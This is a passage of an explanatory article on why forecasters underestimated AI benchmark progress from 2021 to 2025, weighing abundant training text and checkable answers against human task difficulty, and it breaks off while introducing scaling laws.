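# Training Data and Checkable Answers as Explanations for Unexpectedly Fast AI Progress

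## What is the claim, and which forecasts is it meant to explain?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it gets most of its ability from being trained to predict how existing text continues. In 2021 the best of these programs solved about 7% of the problems in a large collection from American high-school mathematics contests. In July 2025 AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious contest of that kind. Language models also improved quickly at programming, translation and professional examinations. Forecasters had made numerical predictions about some of this progress, and most of them were too low.

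One explanation of their error starts from the way developers build such a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word) in a very large collection of text. This produces a base model, which developers then train further. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The score can come from a person who reads the answer or from a verifier, which is any automatic procedure that decides whether an answer is right, such as an answer key, a set of tests that a program has to pass, or a proof checker. A verifier costs almost nothing per answer, so a developer who has one can score millions of attempts.

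The explanation has two parts: data, which concerns pretraining, and checking, which concerns reinforcement learning. The internet contains an enormous amount of prose, program code and worked mathematics, so a model that learns to predict internet text picks up a good deal of skill at all three, whether or not anyone set out to teach it. In reinforcement learning, a model can practise contest problems and programming tasks at great length without a human marker, because a computer can mark the answers or run the tests. The AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy have each argued that AI will master such tasks soonest.

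Abundant training text and checkable answers are different causes, and some tasks have only one of them. A school history essay has plenty of text behind it but no verifier. A newly invented board game has no text, but it has a perfect verifier because the rules determine who won. AI should have improved quickly at essays if abundant text is the main cause of fast progress, and at the game if checking is.

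The claims about training usually come with a claim that forecasters underestimated progress because they neglected training data and checkable answers, and judged a task by how hard it is for people. This could be false even if training data and checkable answers fully explain the progress. Forecasters might have thought hard about training data but got the amounts wrong, or they might have missed something else, such as how much companies would spend. A low forecast is evidence that the forecaster made an error, but the reason for the error needs separate evidence.

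### The Hypermind contest

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems over time. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. About 60 to 70 forecasters took part through Hypermind, a platform where people make predictions for prize money.

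Each benchmark had a modest prize pool of $5,000 for all four years combined. That is about $80 per participant, or $20 per question, with larger payouts for the later years. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probabilities they believe. Participants gave a probability distribution for each question, so Steinhardt could grade their uncertainty as well as their best guess.

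Two of the benchmarks consist of text. MATH, which Steinhardt's own group had released that year, contains problems from contests for the country's best high-school students, and solvers must produce their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The computer-science undergraduates its creators tested scored between 40% and 90%, according to Planned Obsolescence, a publication on AI that reviewed these forecasts in 2023. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) collects multiple-choice questions from high-school, college and professional exams, and random guessing earns about 25%. The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 is a set of videos for a program to classify, and adversarial CIFAR-10 is a set of small images altered to fool the program.

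| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the 90% credible interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

A 90% credible interval is a range that a forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result. If forecasters judge their uncertainty accurately, about 90% of results fall inside such intervals. Here two of the four results fell outside, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the questions were independent. But a better language model raises scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the questions were not independent, and the 5% figure makes the forecasters look somewhat worse than they were.

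The forecasts for MATH were still far too low. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Models made roughly the four years of expected progress in one year. Planned Obsolescence noted that the forecasters had thought a score above 20% by June 2022 extremely unlikely, yet Steinhardt had written in 2021 that their forecasts were more aggressive than his own. The creators of MATH had also seen accuracy rise very slowly as models grew, and had concluded that substantial progress would require new algorithms if that trend continued. A forecaster who extended that trend would therefore also have predicted scores that were too low.

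The timing of one result exaggerates the error for 2022. Google published the 50.3% score on June 30, the day the question resolved. The score came from Minerva, a model Google had trained further on mathematical text. If Google had waited until July 1, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the same forecasters predicted 21% for June 2023, so that forecast would still have been far too low.

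A small part of the error came from the forecasting platform, Hypermind. On some questions it capped the width of the distributions that participants could enter, which made their intervals narrower than their real uncertainty. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about the cap at the time and later estimated its effect on his forecasts. He estimated that if he could have entered wider distributions, there was perhaps a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval, and a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

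This excuse can be checked because Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, which used software without such a cap. Samotsvety's forecast for the 2026 MATH score put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile, so the group gave roughly a three in four chance that the score would still be below 50.3% four years after Google had reached it.

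The big surprises in the forecasting contest came on the two text benchmarks, while results on the two vision benchmarks were close to the forecasts, one slightly above and one slightly below. This pattern fits the training-data part of the explanation, but it rests on only four data points. The results don't support the part about checkable answers, because all four benchmarks have answer keys, and a computer can mark an image label as easily as the answer to a contest problem. If automatic checking were enough to make progress unexpectedly fast, progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 should have beaten the forecasts, but it fell slightly short of them.

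### The second year

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, graded the next round of forecasts. By June 30, 2023, the best score on MATH was 69.6% and the best on MMLU was 86.4%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-4. The Hypermind forecasters could revise their numbers until August 14, 2022, well after the Minerva result. This time the MATH score fell within their range, but the MMLU score was again far outside the range they gave for it. Their median for MMLU in the summer of 2022 was 72.5%, and Steinhardt had said publicly that this looked too low, because just combining two published techniques would have given about 74%.

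Other forecasters did better. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and the results fell fairly close to his median, at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better still. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats this comparison and treats which kinds of forecaster predict AI best as a key input for weighting longer-range forecasts. Two questions in one year are weak evidence about which kinds are best, but they are enough to show that a person who paid attention could have forecast the second year's progress fairly well, which matters for any claim that forecasters failed to see something.

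Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He put the gain on MATH at 18 percentage points and roughly estimated what had caused it. He guessed that 5 points came from GPT-4 being bigger than Minerva, 4 from a better balance between model size and training data, and 2 from training on more data, with 1 point lost to less specialised mathematical training. He credited the largest share, 8 points, to a step in which OpenAI's researchers had a model write solutions to practice problems, kept the solutions that reached the correct final answer, and trained the model on those.

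This is one well-informed person's guess, and the researchers had meant that last step only to teach the model a tidy format. Still, both halves of the explanation appear in it. The 8 points depend on an answer key, which was needed to throw out the wrong solutions. Steinhardt also listed among his mistakes that he had forgotten future models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. His forecast was accurate anyway, since he estimated that this omission put it off by only about 2 points.

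### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The larger record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Most of the tournament concerned long-run dangers. On these, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups were not much closer to agreement after four months of discussion. The participants also answered short-run questions about AI benchmarks.

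The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four of these questions concerned AI performance on MATH, MMLU, the olympiad and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension over long passages. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of the four, as reported in the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

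| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is the starkest case. Contestants sat the papers on July 15 and 16, 2025. Just before that, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* reported that no AI system had scored the equivalent of a gold medal. AI systems did so within the month. A common way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0. The superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have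 scored 0.25.

Participants last changed these forecasts in October 2022, so the forecasts don't show that anyone was still sceptical just before the event. Opinion moved a long way after that date. In Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the probability stood at 82% while traders were still arguing about whether the models could handle combinatorics. The claim therefore has to explain why the result would have surprised people in 2021 and 2022, many of whom had raised their estimates by 2025.

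General caution about technology does not explain these forecasters' pessimism about AI, because the same people expected too much of climate technology. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air, and the experts' median was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be.

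Experts in AI also underestimated its progress. The domain experts assigned the AI outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but still only about 25% on average. Part of their lead may come from knowing about recent results. Steinhardt points out that in the tournament's first stage the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, apparently unaware that Minerva had just scored 50%. They later raised their forecasts, but Steinhardt judged that the revised forecasts were probably still on the low side.

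Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in both failed to beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. The institute attributes some of the formula's success to questions about slow-moving quantities and about unlikely events that did not happen. Still, any theory of forecasting AI should at least beat that formula, and asking about training data and checkable answers is useful to a forecaster only if it does so.

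An analysis of Metaculus forecasts about AI, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, cites a July 2021 study of 64 resolved questions. The study found weak and inconclusive evidence that the forecasts had been biased towards faster progress than occurred. It appeared a month before the Hypermind contest opened, so a forecaster who looked up the record in August 2021 would have found no reason to raise their forecasts, and perhaps a slight reason to lower them.

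### Programming, and milestones without a score

Programming has fewer recorded forecasts than mathematics. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach each of many milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, by 2023 the experts had proved reasonably well calibrated overall, but language tasks, including programming, had advanced faster than they expected, and robotics and game-playing more slowly.

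Game-playing does not fit a simple version of the explanation well. The winner of a game is easy to check automatically, and a program can produce endless practice material by playing against itself, yet the experts expected faster progress in games than occurred. Perhaps they already knew about these advantages, in which case they did not neglect automatic checks, at least where the checks were obvious. They underestimated progress in language, where few milestones had an automatic check in 2016.

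Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, and the forecasts were worse. The experts expected AI to need years before it could write an essay for a high-school history class, or beat an expert at answering factual questions that are easy to look up. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. No verifier can grade a history essay, so automatic checking can't explain this surprise, and abundant training text is the obvious alternative.

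Forecasts about an actual programming benchmark came only at the end of 2024, when AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, opened a survey on the coming year. The questions covered five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model real problem reports from open-source software projects and uses the projects' own tests to check its fixes. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) counts 421 respondents between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. This time the median forecast was mostly on target across the benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

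OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and claimed a score of about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, so later respondents knew that the baseline had risen. The one-year horizon also helped, but the Hypermind forecasters had the same horizon when they missed MATH by 38 points. The contrast suggests that forecasters had learned something in the meantime. Four years of rapidly rising benchmark scores would have taught them to guess higher, even if they never considered training data or checkable answers.

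### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Models now score too close to the maximum on MATH for it to measure much further progress. They scored above 97% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset that developers now commonly report, in the year for which Samotsvety had thought a score below 50.3% more likely than not. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, already close to the 89.8% that the test's creators estimated for experts in each subject. AI systems took a little longer to reach a perfect score at the olympiad. In 2025, the systems that reached gold-medal scores all failed the sixth problem, typically the hardest. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems earned a perfect 42 out of 42 at the olympiad in Shanghai in July 2026.

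### Other ways to explain the surprise

The tournament's participants also underestimated training budgets, an error not tied to any particular task. Superforecasters and experts both predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate in 2023 and expected the figure to pass $1 billion by 2025. The experts had started with much higher numbers and lowered them after discussion with the others. People who expect small budgets will expect weak models, so they would predict low scores on MATH even if they had not neglected data or checks. Greater computing power is thus one rival to the explanation from data and checks. The others are new training methods, which may have raised scores with the same data and checks, and benchmarks that were easier for a machine than anyone had supposed.

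## Did forecasters judge tasks by how hard they are for people?

Few forecasters gave written reasons for their forecasts. Some who did cited how hard a task is for people, but more reasoned from past scores or from what they thought machines could do.

### Mathematics

Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the Hypermind forecasts, appealed most clearly to how hard a task is for people. In 2021 the forecasters expected a score of 52% on MATH by 2025. He found this hard to believe, and wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. He thought most people would get fewer than half the problems right, and wrote that he would be pretty impressed by a system that passed 50% and "super-impressed" by one that reached 80%.

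The human scores in the MATH paper would have encouraged this view. The lowest score among the university students tested was 40%, so a program scoring 50% would have beaten one of them. Such scores show how a program at 50% compares with people, but not how quickly programs will reach 50%.

Steinhardt's second reason, the current score of 6.9%, concerned machines rather than people. The two reasons are also hard to separate in other people's remarks, because in 2021 both led to the same pessimistic forecast. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them that the dataset was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what models could do, and Steinhardt was somewhat worried about this himself. The critic may have been thinking of how students struggle with contest problems, or only of how badly the models had done.

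The Hypermind forecasters were more optimistic than Steinhardt, and professional forecasters don't usually work by judging how hard a task is for people. Steinhardt lists the methods they use as base rates (how often events of a given kind have happened), reference classes (sets of past cases similar enough to learn from), trend extrapolation, and combining the views of different experts. He also said he was curious how they had reached their numbers for MATH, so their method there is uncertain. But starting from the score of 6.9%, each forecast is about 1.5 to 1.8 times the one before, which looks more like extending a growth rate than judging how hard the problems are.

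Forecasters could have made a better forecast by using a good reference class, without considering difficulty. After the 2022 result, one reader pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which a program guesses the last word of a passage. The best score on LAMBADA rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it, almost exactly as on MATH. People find LAMBADA easy, so a forecaster who grouped benchmarks by human difficulty would not have made the comparison. The reader acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight, and one well-chosen precedent is weak evidence.

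The same reader also argued that forecasters in 2021 had reason to give much wider intervals. Researchers had tried very few models on MATH, and the weakest may have been so bad at arithmetic that they had no chance on most problems. A model that became reliable at elementary algebra might then solve many new problems at once. Forecasters couldn't have learned this from students' scores, because it depends on how a program fails.

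### The survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey is better evidence about forecasters' reasoning because it collected written reasons as well as numbers. But only a few dozen of the 421 respondents gave reasons, and the respondents were an unusual group. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

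| Benchmark | Content | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research problems | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real problem reports from software projects | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Contest problems in computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday office chores on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
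| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a participant starts from and a score of 1 matches human experts. The other scores are percentages of tasks solved. The figures in brackets include o3, which OpenAI announced during the survey.

If the respondents had judged these benchmarks by human difficulty, they should have been too pessimistic about FrontierMath and too optimistic about OSWorld, where a typical task is to add page numbers to a document. Instead, the median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and about 13 points too low for OSWorld. News about o3 helped with FrontierMath, since later respondents knew that the score had already jumped from 2% to 24%. Even so, the results are close to the reverse of what judging by human difficulty would produce.

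Cybench produced the largest error. Its tasks come from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants look for weaknesses in computer programs. Epoch AI guesses that two mistakes made the forecasts too low. Some respondents wrote that they expected the benchmark to be quite hard, instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because these would suggest that a model could carry out real cyberattacks. The first mistake is the survey's best example of forecasters relying on difficulty, but Epoch AI couldn't tell how respondents had turned "quite hard" into a number, and they could have meant hard for a machine.

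Respondents with high forecasts gave different reasons. Those who predicted 1.2 or more on RE-Bench tended to say that developers would work hard to improve at such tasks, that the tasks suited reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), and that the tasks offered fast feedback, which is close to the idea of a checkable answer. The result was 1.13, so these respondents were slightly too optimistic. Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement. Those below 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called the number a naive guess.

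This comparison is imperfect because the 1.13 comes from running one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks other models available at the time could have scored higher, which would have made the optimists' forecasts look more accurate. Some respondents also predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores the survey had listed for the tasks, which suggests they hadn't looked closely at the benchmark.

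On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high. Some respondents who overshot had argued that coding tasks especially suit reasoning models. Others said that companies train their models to do well on this benchmark, or that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped near 81%. Faulty questions don't seem to explain it, since separate analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and the models Epoch AI had tested had between them solved 87% of the problems.

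By the end of 2024, some forecasters were asking whether developers could train a model on a task. The survey can't show how many were asking this in 2021.

### The olympiad bet

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how smoothly AI would advance, looked for a near-term event to which they would assign different probabilities. They settled on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he gave an 8% chance that an AI system would be able to win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

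They bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if an AI won gold, because he had assigned the event twice the probability that Christiano had, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain the logarithm of 0.92/0.84, which is about an eighth of a bit. The second stake is small because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. Christiano's 8% is close to the 8.6% that the domain experts gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

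In the comments, Christiano explained why he had revised his numbers a good deal after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He was most confident that the hardest olympiad problems would be very hard for machines. He gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, chosen by a fixed rule that usually picked problem 6. But contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems. Two of the six are often nearly mechanical, and he expected that a determined programmer could solve most of the geometry by brute-force calculation, without any AI. Some inequalities and equations were also much easier for machines than for people. With four olympiads to try, one might happen to have problems that suited a computer.

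This is the opposite of judging tasks by how hard they are for people. Christiano pointed out that human contestants who can solve the hardest problems tend to win gold, but that the connection is much noisier for machines. Thinking about this raised his probability of a gold medal. Later results bore out his view of geometry, where a system combining a language model with symbolic reasoning solved 27 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 25.9 for human gold medallists.

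He also considered data. His forecast for the hardest problem could fail if the problem turned out to be a special case of something already proved, and he thought this might become more likely if researchers wrote many more formal proofs, written in a language that a computer can check. But he was thinking of a small specialised collection, and he put the risk at under 1%.

A commenter who had served on the jury of another elite contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, thought that a program with dedicated solvers might have scored 35 of the 42 points at the 2015 olympiad without being remotely able to solve the hardest problem.

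Yudkowsky gave fewer reasons, and said he would have to look into the matter before going much above 16%. He wrote of a key trick, comparable to the combination of neural networks and tree search that AlphaGo used to master the board game Go, and acknowledged that someone might already have published it. His argument was about algorithms and did not consider how hard the task is for people.

The bet is therefore a poor example of forecasters being misled by how hard tasks are for people. Christiano thought carefully about which problems would be easy for a machine, with some attention to search and data, and still gave a probability as low as the tournament's experts did. He wrongly expected that machines would remain unable to solve the problems that brute force could not solve.

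### Moravec's paradox

AI researchers had a famous warning against judging how hard a task is for computers by how hard it is for people. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the human brain does both extremely well and without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He argued that it feels difficult because people haven't mastered it, and that it may not require much computation. On this view, how hard a task feels to people is a bad measure of how much computation a machine needs to do it.

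The experts in Katja Grace's 2016 survey may have given this warning too little weight, since they expected too much progress in robotics and too little in language. But they also expected too much progress in games, which Moravec had considered easy for machines.

A stronger version of Moravec's paradox says that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. It still uses human difficulty to predict AI difficulty, but in reverse. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested this claim. A test would require taking a sample of all tasks, rating how hard each one is for people and for machines, and checking whether the ratings go in opposite directions.

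Narayanan thinks the paradox seems true because of the tasks researchers find interesting. Judging the brightness of an image and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both people and machines, so nobody discusses them. Predicting stock prices and reading an undeciphered script are hard for both, so few serious researchers work on them. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, and anyone who looks only at those will see an inverse relationship between human and machine difficulty, even if there is none among tasks in general.

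He also gives a case where the paradox would have misled a forecaster. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until around 2012, when neural networks improved at it dramatically. The improvement came after researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processors, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book, and not from any change in the evolutionary history of human sight.

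Narayanan speculates that a lack of verifiers may be what limits reasoning. A program can improve at chess because it gets immediate and accurate feedback on millions of attempts, but it can't get such feedback on millions of legal arguments. His objection to the paradox also applies to this suggestion. Chess and law are two striking examples, and a rule about verifiers needs testing on a broad sample of tasks, as does a rule about human difficulty.

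### Where human time predicts success

The strongest defence of judging tasks by how hard they are for people comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The tasks take a person from about a second to about 30 hours. One three-second task is to say which of four files is a shell script, a nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input to a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

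METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and compared the average success rate of all the models with the logarithm of the human time. A straight line accounted for about 83% of the variation in success rate between tasks, a correlation of about −0.91, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

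The researchers used this relationship to define a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. If a task takes people time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, their formula gives the odds of success as (*h*/*t*) raised to a power β, which they estimate for each model. If β is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model has even odds on a one-hour task, odds of 1 to 4 on a four-hour task (a 20% chance), and odds of 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task (an 80% chance).

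So human time was a good guide to which software tasks AI could do. But a task's difficulty for people also depends on how few people can do it and how much training they need. David Rein, one of the METR researchers, says in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that METR tries to leave expertise out of its measure. It looks for people with the relevant skills and counts their time only when they succeed. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gives the example of multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation. Each might take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can solve the equation.

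METR's result therefore doesn't support a forecaster who expected an olympiad gold medal to come late because so few people can win one. Rein called difficulty for people an important way to measure AI, but said it misses much of what people can do and AI systems can't. In September 2025, models could solve olympiad problems but still struggled with tasks not much harder than booking a flight. Rein also said METR hadn't systematically compared human time with every other measure of difficulty.

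How long a task takes people also depends on who is timed. When METR tested models on changes to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed a later version of METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and allowed the relationship between human time and AI difficulty to be nonlinear. The relationship was strong overall but nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one, although a forecaster who relied on human time would have expected a clear gap.

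### Ranking tasks within a field and comparing fields

All of METR's tasks involve software or closely related research, and a computer scores every one. The amount of relevant text on the internet probably differs little from task to task. The time people need for a task can therefore predict AI success very well within this collection, even if training data and automatic scoring determine how fast AI advances in software as a whole. A forecaster comparing software with another field has to allow for everything besides human time that differs between the two.

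The same distinction holds in mathematics. Within the field, difficulty for people roughly predicts the order in which AI systems learn to solve problems. They did well on school contest problems before they did well at the olympiad, and in 2025 even the systems with gold-medal scores failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. Difficulty for people is a much worse guide to whether AI systems will solve olympiad problems before they can complete errands on the internet.

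METR found that the time a task takes people did not fully account for how hard it was for AI, even among METR's own tasks. The researchers rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel, used up a limited resource or required coordination in real time. Among tasks of equal length, the average success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional kind. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Their sample therefore contains few of the tasks for which human time is likely to be a poor guide to difficulty for AI.

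Outside software the relationship is weaker. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried its method on questions about videos, how long a task took people had little correlation with AI success. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on text-based tasks from their jobs, also found no steep relationship between the length of a task and AI success, either overall or within each type of work. The researchers point out that METR's tasks tend to have a definite solution, such as finding a particular bug, while ordinary office work often doesn't. But they studied only tasks on which they thought a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, which leaves out many of the tasks that AI does worst and could make the relationship look weaker than it is.

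Even a perfect ranking of tasks by difficulty would not have been enough to predict when models could do each one. Models will probably complete a programming task that takes a person one hour before they complete one that takes ten, but the interval between the two depends on how quickly models improve. The Hypermind forecasters expected a much lower score on MATH than on MMLU in 2022, and they were right about the order but wrong about how quickly models would improve.

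## How does abundant text make a task learnable?

In pretraining, a large model repeats one exercise trillions of times. It reads part of a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text is "The line y = 4x + 3 has a slope of 4". After reading as far as "slope of", the model might give "4" a probability of 0.2. The training program looks up the token that follows and calculates the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Here the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, changing each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model later gives "4" a probability of 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero.

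A language model can learn to predict the next word from any existing page without anyone labelling it, because the page already contains the correct answer. A program that learns to recognise animals in photographs usually needs people to say which animal is in each one.

Predicting text teaches many skills because different pages call for different predictions. Doing the algebra helps a model predict the next line of an algebra solution, and working out what the earlier lines of a program do helps it predict the next one. But a model can also lower its loss with cruder methods, such as guessing that the answer to a school exercise is a small whole number. Training will push it to learn the algebra only if the text contains enough examples where the crude guess fails, which is one reason the amount of text matters.

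This kind of answer key differs from a verifier because it records what an author wrote, including any mistakes, and can't be used to check a new solution that the model writes.

### The early case for data

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Microsoft researchers Banko and Brill (2001) argued that their field was neglecting the text available to it. They pointed out that hundreds of billions of words were online, while researchers still developed and compared most language programs using a million words or fewer. The task they chose was deciding which of several easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", belongs in a sentence. Any well-edited text already contains the right choice, so no one has to label the answers by hand.

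In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill trained five learning methods on up to a billion words. The worst method with about 20 million words did better than the best method with one million. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in text and was still rising at a billion words. A researcher who stopped at a million words, as researchers had until then, would have seen accuracy appear to level off.

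The choice of method still mattered in this experiment. The simplest method counted which word had most often appeared between the same two neighbours. It was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Banko and Brill also looked at a sample of the errors another method still made after a billion words. They judged that more text could fix 57% of them, but that 42% depended on context the method could not use.

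Free answers mattered because paying people for them was expensive. Banko and Brill estimated that checking a grammatical label on each of a billion words would take people 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira used the same idea to explain which language tasks computers had learned. The biggest successes were speech recognition and translation, although both are much harder than sorting documents by topic. The researchers argued that people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, for example at news agencies and in the European Union, and this work produces huge collections of inputs with matching outputs. Few people label the nouns and verbs in a text unless a researcher pays them to. The paper thus gave the data half of the explanation for fast progress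 12 years before the Hypermind contest, and warned that a task's difficulty was a poor guide to whether computers would learn it.

Their evidence was a handful of successes. *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an Edge essay on the same theme, gives more, including a 1994 breakthrough in speech recognition that used a ten-year-old algorithm and a three-year-old dataset. It also cites the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using a 14-year-old algorithm and a six-year-old collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. Deep Blue is a weak example because much of its strength came from special chips that searched millions of positions a second. The list also leaves out large datasets that led to nothing, and Narayanan finds a similar selectivity in Moravec's paradox.

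The language programs of 2009 mostly worked by memorising how often short sequences of words occurred, and Halevy and colleagues thought this was a good policy for anyone with enough text. But a table of five-word sequences is little help with a mathematics problem that nobody has written down before. To solve new problems, a program has to learn something more general from the text, and neural networks got better at this as they were trained on more of it.

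### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training text. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

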